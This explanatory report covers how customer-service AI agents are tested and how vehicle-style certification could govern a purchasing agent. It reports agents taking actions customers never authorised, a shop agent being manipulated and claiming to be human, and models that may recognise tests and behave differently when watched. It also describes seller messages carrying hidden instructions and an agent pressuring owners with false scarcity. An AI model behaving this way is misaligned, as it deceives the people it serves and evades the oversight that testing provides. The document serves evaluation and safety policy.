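1. The testers give a hidden goal to a simulated user, an AI model that plays the customer. In one task, the customer has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a bank card. The agent learns this only through the conversation.
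2. The testers also write rules for important moments. One such rule is that if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one was in a jacket pocket. The model improvises everything the rules don't cover.
3. The agent searches 698 documents for the bank's policies and for the tools it may use. In the lost-wallet task, the policy for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel the card, although the customer asked for a freeze.
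4. After the conversation, a program compares the bank's database with the correct final state. An agent that chats pleasantly and cancels the wrong card fails.
5. The testers repeat the task to see whether the agent succeeds every time.

The share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt is called pass^1. The share it completes in all of four attempts is pass^4. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* gives both figures for the best model in March and May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has the top score at the start of December:

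| Date | Best model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not listed |

Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its score isn't strictly comparable with Sierra's. The next two models, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, are within 0.8 points of the leader, a gap of less than one task out of 97. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, shared the lead in Artificial Analysis' general index in September but isn't in the top three here, perhaps because Artificial Analysis hasn't run it on this test.

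GPT-5.5 succeeded on all four attempts at 20.6% of tasks (its pass^4 score). If it had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, that figure would be only about 2% (0.374⁴), so it reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. A bank that knew which requests it reliably fails could send them to a person.

Searching for documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best one completed only 39.7% of tasks. Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then took others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. This mistake is partly a wrong prediction about what the customer would want.

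Agents do much better on the older τ-bench tasks, which cover airlines, shops and phone companies. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% on the phone-company tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, so some of the old scores are unreliable. Sierra corrected many tasks in the March release.

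Voice tests add a customer who interrupts. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, a language model decides every two seconds whether the simulated caller should cut in, give way or make a listening noise such as "uh-huh". When the benchmark launched, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and a caller who didn't interrupt, but 26–38% under realistic conditions. Sierra says voice models have improved very quickly since then. Testers can adjust the simulated caller's patience, but to set it realistically, somebody still has to find out how patient real callers are.

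### 451 people take the simulator's place

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger studies followed in early 2026, both using older τ-bench tasks.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then had 31 AI models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent serving both the human and the AI customers.

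The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the user than when people did. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, differed from the human customers in these ways:

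| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain in tone | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated users also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people often waited for the agent to ask. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain or accuse, while simulated users more often politely tried something else. The researchers counted these reactions by matching words and phrases, so the numbers are approximate. Even so, the simulated users broadly resemble the simulated drivers who always make room for a merging car.

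Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble real people into a score out of 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

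They also found a problem with the automatic check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successes, but only about 67% of those that passed. Errors in the tasks may explain part of this, since the study used the version with known errors. Customers can also want things the company doesn't, so someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids may well call the conversation a success. But a company can't use the check to measure whether customers think they got what they came for if the two are barely related.

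### Averages that hide the errors

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a shop agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run every task five times with a simulated user and picked three at each success rate from 0% to 100%.

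The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. At a typical difficulty level, the two rates differed by about 15 points, but many of these differences canceled out in the averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

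The first of these gaps may be partly due to chance. An agent that can complete a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. That doesn't explain why people did worse on the 60% tasks, although three tasks are a small sample to generalize from.

Differences between groups were also large. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke AAVE. The simulated user also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers. An average score would hide these differences, much as a low overall crash rate can hide a fault that affects only children near schools.

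Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. In most of the other failures with people, the person had misunderstood the task, been ambiguous or done only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might never teach it to cope with a confused customer.

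An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. When the researchers replaced one Claude model with a newer one as the customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by about nine points without improving the agent. If the same model plays both agent and customer, the two may also share mistaken assumptions, as a car's prediction software and its simulated pedestrians can.

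Neither study captures everything real customers do. Participants followed instructions, and the lost luggage or unwanted shoes weren't theirs. People with their own money at stake are probably less patient. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see if the ranking of agents changes. Those people should include speakers of several dialects, given the evidence from Seshadri and colleagues.

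### Selling tungsten cubes at a loss

Field trials let people pursue their own goals. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers and sold goods to the staff.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but employees talked it into bad deals, including selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It lost money over time, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

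None of this required hacking. Claudius had to predict which customers were asking for a reasonable favor and which were testing what they could get away with, and it agreed too readily. A simulated user with a fixed goal would probably not have thought of the cubes.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The shop now used stronger models and had branches in New York and London, and The Decoder reports that it had become profitable. AllMind AI's *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, reports that Claudius also got a customer database and could see its inventory, and that a second agent acted as chief executive. Customers could still manipulate the agents, and the shop nearly broke the Onion Futures Act, a US law against trading onion futures.

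Anthropic changed the models, tools and management together, so we can't tell from the profit which change helped. Many customers also knew a lot about language models and enjoyed tricking one, so the shop probably had more mischief than an ordinary shop would, and perhaps less serious fraud. The experiment is still good evidence that people will find weaknesses that testers' scripts don't cover.

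The other party may also be an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold things for people. One agent had permission to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and asked to buy 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The selling agent replied that it was delighted they were going to "a fellow Claude". A human seller might have been more suspicious, so friendly deals between copies of one model are weak evidence about how agents bargain with people.

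### When the agent recognizes the test

Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety testing, found increased signs of this.

Suppose an agent misleads customers in 1% of real conversations but never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognizes all 3,000 conversations in a test, the testers will see no failures. By the rule of three, they would conclude with 95% confidence that it misleads fewer than one customer in 1,000. The true rate is ten times that limit, and running 30,000 more tests that the agent recognizes would make the testers more confident in their wrong conclusion.

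Driving software can also behave differently in a test, for instance because a dummy doesn't look quite like a person, but engineers can measure that difference by showing the software both. The software doesn't detect that it is being tested and drive more carefully. The closest vehicle example is Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for it and regulators could ban it. An AI model, however, may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

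A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it normally would, so testers have to check, for example by comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in similar real conversations. More realistic simulated users might also make tests harder to recognize, because a customer who is always polite and supplies every order number at once may be a clue.

### Behavior that the scores leave out

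A high score on the banking test is good evidence that an agent can find a company's policy and apply it while a fairly cooperative customer explains what they want. A high pass^4 score shows that it can do this repeatedly. The shop trial shows that an agent can make money from real customers and still be easy to manipulate.

None of these tests scores the agent's predictions. The banking test checks the final database, so an agent that misreads a customer but succeeds by luck gets the same score as one that understood the customer. Testers could have the agent write down what it expects the customer to say next, with a probability, and compare thousands of these forecasts with the actual replies. The agent might not act on these forecasts, but testers would at least see systematic errors, for example about angry customers.

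The tests also concentrate on the person in the conversation. The banking test includes no one like the store employee who has to respond when a Dot disputes a price, and who may get hundreds of similar requests that week.

A simulated user who starts each conversation from the same instructions learns nothing from earlier ones, so simulated users also can't show how people will adapt over a year. Anthropic's employees took less than a month to adapt. Customers may learn which phrases get a refund and share them online, much as pedestrians may learn that a robotaxi will stop.

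## What vehicle certification offers for AI agents

An AI agent that deals with strangers on its owner's behalf could go through much the same approval process as a robotaxi. Seven methods from vehicle certification seem worth trying: a bounded domain, written assumptions about people, a safety case, a reference human, staged release, incident reports, and the power to restrict part of a service.

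Suppose an agent buys used laptops and bicycles. It searches listings, questions sellers, haggles and pays. Its owners use it to make 100,000 purchases a month, at an average of $300 each. The agent and its numbers are invented, and the rules suggested for it are inferred from the vehicle record rather than taken from a published scheme.

### Where the agent may shop

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain from vehicles to AI in general. It observes that most assessments of algorithms look at general properties and ignore the conditions in which the system will work. The buying agent's domain might be:

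- used laptops and bicycles only
- up to $500 per item and $1,000 a month
- three marketplaces that refund buyers when an item isn't as described
- payment only through the marketplace's own checkout
- up to 20 messages to a seller before the agent checks with its owner

The limits on money are the strongest, because a payment service can enforce them no matter what a seller tells the agent. For the same reason, keeping Waymo's cars off freeways was more dependable than the earlier software fixes.

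Other limits are easier to cross because people can deliberately lure an agent past them. For example, a seller can write that the checkout is broken and ask for a bank transfer. When snowfall takes a car outside its domain, no one is trying to mislead it.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes limiting how many steps in a row an agent may take without a human. It argues that the risk comes from long sequences, because developers can spot and exclude dangerous single actions. This doesn't fit shopping very well, since an agent can read 200 listings without doing harm but can do harm with one payment to the wrong person, and the developer can't exclude payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state how independently an agent may work, with stricter evaluation of long-term planning at the top levels. Like SAE's levels for cars, these certificates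 would show who is in charge but not how well the agent behaves.

The domain of a general-purpose agent is much harder to define than that of an automated vehicle. The apps that OpenAI's Dots can use form about 8 million possible pairs, and nobody can describe that domain the way a carmaker describes a city's streets. A company could still certify an agent for one task at a time, such as buying bicycles, and require the owner's approval for everything else.

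### Five assumptions about sellers

IEEE 2846 has developers write down what they assume about other road users. A developer could do the same for sellers:

| Assumption | What the agent does about it |
|---|---|
| At most 1 seller in 20 misdescribes an item | Buys only where the marketplace gives refunds |
| At most 1 in 200 accounts older than a year belongs to a fraudster | Deals only with accounts that old |
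| Any message may contain instructions meant to take control of the agent | Never lets a seller's text change its limits or payment method |
| A seller may read "I could do $300" as a firm offer and turn other buyers away | States whether an offer is binding, and honors it if so |
| Some sellers don't know what their item is worth | Asks its owner before paying less than half the usual price |

Officials could check the rates of misdescription and fraud against marketplace records. The assumption about hidden instructions has no rate because it is that anyone might use them. This does little harm here, since an honest seller has no need to change the agent's limits. The assumptions about firm offers and underpriced items protect the seller, who, like a pedestrian, never agreed to take part.

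If 1 purchase in 200 goes to a fraudster, the average loss is $1.50 per purchase before refunds. Suppose fraudsters then learn that the agent trusts old accounts and start buying them. If the fraud rate rises to 1 in 20, the loss is $15 per purchase, or $1.5 million a month. The assumption was accurate when the developer wrote it, but it became false because fraudsters responded to the agent's reliance on it.

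### A conversation has no top speed

Pedestrians can't exploit a car designer's assumption that nobody will run at 15 m/s, because people can't run that fast. But a seller dealing with an AI agent can write anything, including a message chosen because the agent's designers didn't expect it.

This limits how well another vehicle certification method would work for agents. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and a range over which the inputs may vary, and that the developer then show statistically that the system complies. The paper tests this on an automatic emergency braking system. The failure probability would transfer to agents easily enough, but the range of inputs would not. Slightly altering a camera image usually leaves the pedestrian in it, but adding three characters turns "the frame is cracked" into its opposite, "the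 frame isn't cracked." It therefore seems wiser to limit what the agent can do in reply than to rely on people's messages staying within a set range.

An agent can also persuade the person it predicts. A car can influence a pedestrian by edging forward, but it can't use words to persuade them. Suppose 60 of 100 owners would approve a $200 upgrade after reading a plain description, but 85 approve when the agent writes that only two are left. If the agent had forecast 85%, an accuracy test would reward it for pressuring 25 people into approving. Testers could instead show a random group of owners a description written by someone else and check whether fewer approve.

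The safety argument for an AI agent has to cover its owner as well as the people it deals with, because the owner may be hostile. A robotaxi passenger can't order the car to tailgate somebody, but an agent's job is to follow its owner's instructions, and an owner might use it to wear down a seller with repeated messages.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases have become popular among developers of the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the interest to proposals from 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since drawn on in their safety policies. The UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of such cases, including an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Much of this work concerns catastrophes rather than how a model treats a customer.

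Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think frontier AI safety cases use that field's term but leave out much of its method. In a typical frontier case, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also criticize a published framework that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

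Both criticisms apply to the buying agent. Suppose it deals with 3,000 simulated sellers and never pays a fraudster. The developer still has to argue that simulated fraudsters cheat as inventively as real ones, which is doubtful. An argument from design would be stronger. The developer could put payments in a separate program that never reads sellers' messages and blocks any payment over $500 or outside the marketplace's checkout. A seller's messages then couldn't raise the limit, but they could still persuade the agent to buy a bad bicycle for $500 or less.

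Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. The vehicle record partly supports both sides, since a written case exposes assumptions but may never reach a reader who would challenge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors review a company's safety cases as well as its raw evaluation results, which is more than California's DMV routinely collects from robotaxi companies.

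OpenAI is more cautious about how rigorous safety cases can be. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and explains that new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. That caution is fair for a whole model, but a safety case should be easier to make for an agent that is only allowed to buy bicycles and laptops, provided that those limits hold.

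### A careful human buyer

The agent's reference human could be a competent and careful person spending a friend's money. Testers could give 200 experienced buyers the same budgets and similar listings, then compare what they paid, how often they were cheated, and whether sellers felt fairly treated.

The comparison would have to begin with the choice of seller, because a careful buyer might never have answered a fraudster's listing. A test that starts with the agent already talking to the fraudster would have the same flaw as Waymo's test, which starts at the car's own speed.

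Careful people also disagree more about haggling than about driving. Some would falsely claim to have a better offer elsewhere. An agent built to copy typical buyers would do that too, so the standard should probably forbid false statements of fact, even though some people make them.

Comparing an agent with a reference human also doesn't account for scale. A person might write to five sellers in an evening, but an agent could write to 500, let each believe a sale was close, and drop 499 of them. No single conversation would look careless, but the marketplace would become worse for everyone.

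Medicine has a more settled idea of what a competent professional would do, and Utah already uses physicians as the benchmark for an AI system that prescribes.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients pay $4.99, provide health information and upload photos of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system may prescribe only certain topical treatments. It must stop or pass the case to a clinician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Utah calls these exclusions hard stops.

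Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's general description of such pilots, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differ on the details:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
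| 2 | The system prescribes and a physician reviews daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

Becker's Hospital Review has the second stage ending with the 500th patient, while KSL has it covering roughly the next 500.

To leave the first stage, a system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. California's mileage minimums have no pass mark like this. But if physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 90%. The mark is also below the 96% that Nolla had already reported from earlier cases.

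The hard-stop requirement can be weaker than it looks. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The state would learn more by counting only the patients who should trigger a hard stop.

Agreement with physicians also can't reveal a mistake that the physicians share. If a patient hides a pregnancy to get a prescription, the system and a physician who reads the same form may both approve it, and this will count as an agreement. The pilot relies on patients telling the truth, but its agreement rate doesn't measure whether they do.

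Reviewing a sample later will miss most of the rare errors. If the system issued 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a random 10% sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

Other parts of the scheme improve on the vehicle rules. Companies must report severe harm or a critical failure within 24 hours, which pauses automatic prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every prescription. Utah also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human, whereas California's old disengagement reports made companies look better when their cars handed control to a human less often.

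Utah has tightened an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so easy renewals in one group don't count as evidence for drugs in another. California's test miles would be better evidence if the state divided them in the same way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly counts of accepted and refused requests. Officials can use those counts to calculate a rate of harm, which readers of Waymo's school-bus recall couldn't do.

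The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it learned of the agreement only after the pilot had started. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals aren't low-risk, because a patient's condition or other medicines may have changed. This is also a criticism of the domain, since a task that sounds routine can depend on facts the system never receives. The state now presents new proposals to a working group of the board.

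Utah's approval may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Releasing the buying agent

The buying agent could go through similar stages, with the owner in the physician's place at first:

| Stage | Who checks | What it takes to advance |
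|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid testers play sellers, and some earn a bonus for cheating the agent | Company staff read every conversation | No payment outside the limits |
| 2. Real sellers | The owner approves every offer and payment | 1,000 purchases, with staff also reading the sellers' side |
| 3. Purchases up to $50 without approval | Staff review each one within a day | 3,000 purchases with no serious incident |
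| 4. Purchases up to $500 without approval | Staff review a random 5% and every complaint | No further stage |

By the rule of three, 3,000 purchases without a serious incident would show with 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once in 1,000 purchases. At least 300 of those purchases should involve a seller who tries to move the payment elsewhere, for the same reason that Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group. If too few real sellers try this, the company could hire people to try it without telling the reviewers.

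*Managing frontier AI risk* sets out OpenAI's stages for its own models, from contained research to internal use and then public release. Internal use helps find faults, but employees are a poor sample of the people an agent will meet.

### What the company would report

Some events should go to the authority within 24 hours:

- a payment outside the owner's limits
- a false statement of fact to a seller, or a denial that the agent is an AI
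- disclosure of the owner's address or bank details to someone who didn't need them
- a threat, or further messages after a seller has asked the agent to stop

Each month the company would also report how many purchases the agent made, how many sellers it contacted, and how many complaints came from owners and how many from sellers.

This is easier than investigating a crash in one respect, because the agent's messages and payments leave a complete written record, whereas a crash investigator often has to infer what a pedestrian saw. But harm from an agent can be slow or invisible. If the agent overpaid by 4%, owners would together lose $1.2 million a month, yet probably nobody would complain about $12. With no dented car or injured person to prompt a report, the authority itself would have to look for harm, for example by comparing a random sample of purchases with market prices and asking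 some sellers a month later how the sale went.

Someone must also be responsible for the problems the reports reveal. The policy group interface finds it unclear whether a developer or a user is responsible when neither intended nor foresaw the harm. For guidance, it looks to Britain's automated-vehicle law, which holds a named company responsible. Utah puts a physician's name on every prescription and requires the company to carry insurance or cover the losses itself. For the buying agent, the simplest equivalent would be a company that must refund the owner before disputing responsibility with others.

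### When every copy makes the same mistake

A rule could restrict the agent if it makes two payments outside its limits within seven days or falls for the same trick twice. Within an hour, all owners would again have to approve any purchase of the kind involved. The restriction would end once the company had explained the cause and the agent had handled 3,000 such purchases under approval without repeating the mistake.

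The rule has to work automatically because every copy of the agent has the same weakness, as did the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup. The buying agent makes about 140 purchases an hour, so a trick that spread online on a Friday evening could affect more than 8,000 purchases by Monday morning. California's DMV took days to act on Waymo's freeway incidents, which would be too slow here.

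An update can also introduce a weakness everywhere at once, as a Waymo update did with school buses. The buying agent's company could at first route only a tenth of purchases to a new version of the agent. The new version would handle 3,000 purchases in nine days, while nine-tenths of the owners would keep a version with a known record. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

### What current laws require

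Several recent rules cover the largest AI developers. AESOP Academy, an education site, describes California's SB 53 in a May 2026 article. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for New York, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois, and a December 2026 Reuters report for the White House Accord.

| Rule | Main duties | Rule on how an agent treats ordinary people |
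|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework every year, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Only in a catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Only in a catastrophe |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | None reported |
| EU AI Act | Assess foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems | A ban on seriously harmful manipulation |
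| White House Accord (voluntary) | Form an internal safety team, and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | None reported |

The American state laws target very large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU's, includes harmful manipulation among its risks. But Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. At a loss of $15 per purchase, the buying agent would have to make about 67 million purchases to cost owners $1 billion, and those losses still wouldn't come from a single incident.

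The EU AI Act comes closest to the vehicle rules. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", much as IEEE 2846 does. However, the definition concerns how people use a system, and a shopping agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's ban on manipulation applies more widely, but only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it may not cover the agent that falsely claims only two are left.

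Ordinary consumer law may do more. Utah requires businesses to disclose when they use generative AI in a consumer transaction, and has confirmed that companies are liable for consumer-protection violations involving AI. Those rules cover deception over a $300 bicycle, but they don't require companies to produce any evidence before releasing an AI system.

Audits could fill part of the gap if someone set their scope. Under the White House Accord, companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until a month later. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. An auditor could test the agent against people paid to cheat it, but none of the rules in the table is known to require this.

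### Whether agents should need approval at all

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, compares language models with driving software in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cummings argues that they share a weakness, because both make statistical guesses about what comes next and neither understands context as a person would. The argument about understanding is weaker than it seems, because a statistical guess can be very good. The comparison of failures is more useful, since a car that brakes for a shadow and an agent that cancels the wrong bank card have both misread an ordinary situation. Cummings also notes that a language model may produce nonsense while a car can kill, but that difference shrinks once the model can prescribe drugs.

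In the talk *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman argues that engineers should meet many separate safety constraints instead of minimizing one overall risk. His subject is AI in physical machines, but the point applies at least as well to the buying agent. Saving owners $2 million a month shouldn't excuse deceiving sellers, just as Waymo's low crash rate didn't excuse passing school buses. Koopman doesn't present vehicle safety as a solved problem that others can copy. At a conference in June, he said that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices" (James, 2026).

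Others draw the opposite lesson from driverless cars. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". It warns that many of the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the United States would impose costly and contradictory duties. Waymo's record gives this argument some support, since its cars could not have prevented any injuries if they had been kept off the road until proven safe.

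Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes one reply, that a drug company can't skip the rules for trials on the grounds that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling. Somebody also has to measure the results, and an agent's harms are much easier to miss than a crash.

Regulators can also take a middle course between approving everything in advance and waiting for results. Utah's office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. By that standard, a refundable $50 purchase could probably go ahead with monthly reports and no prior approval, but a person should initially check every first prescription and every irreversible payment.
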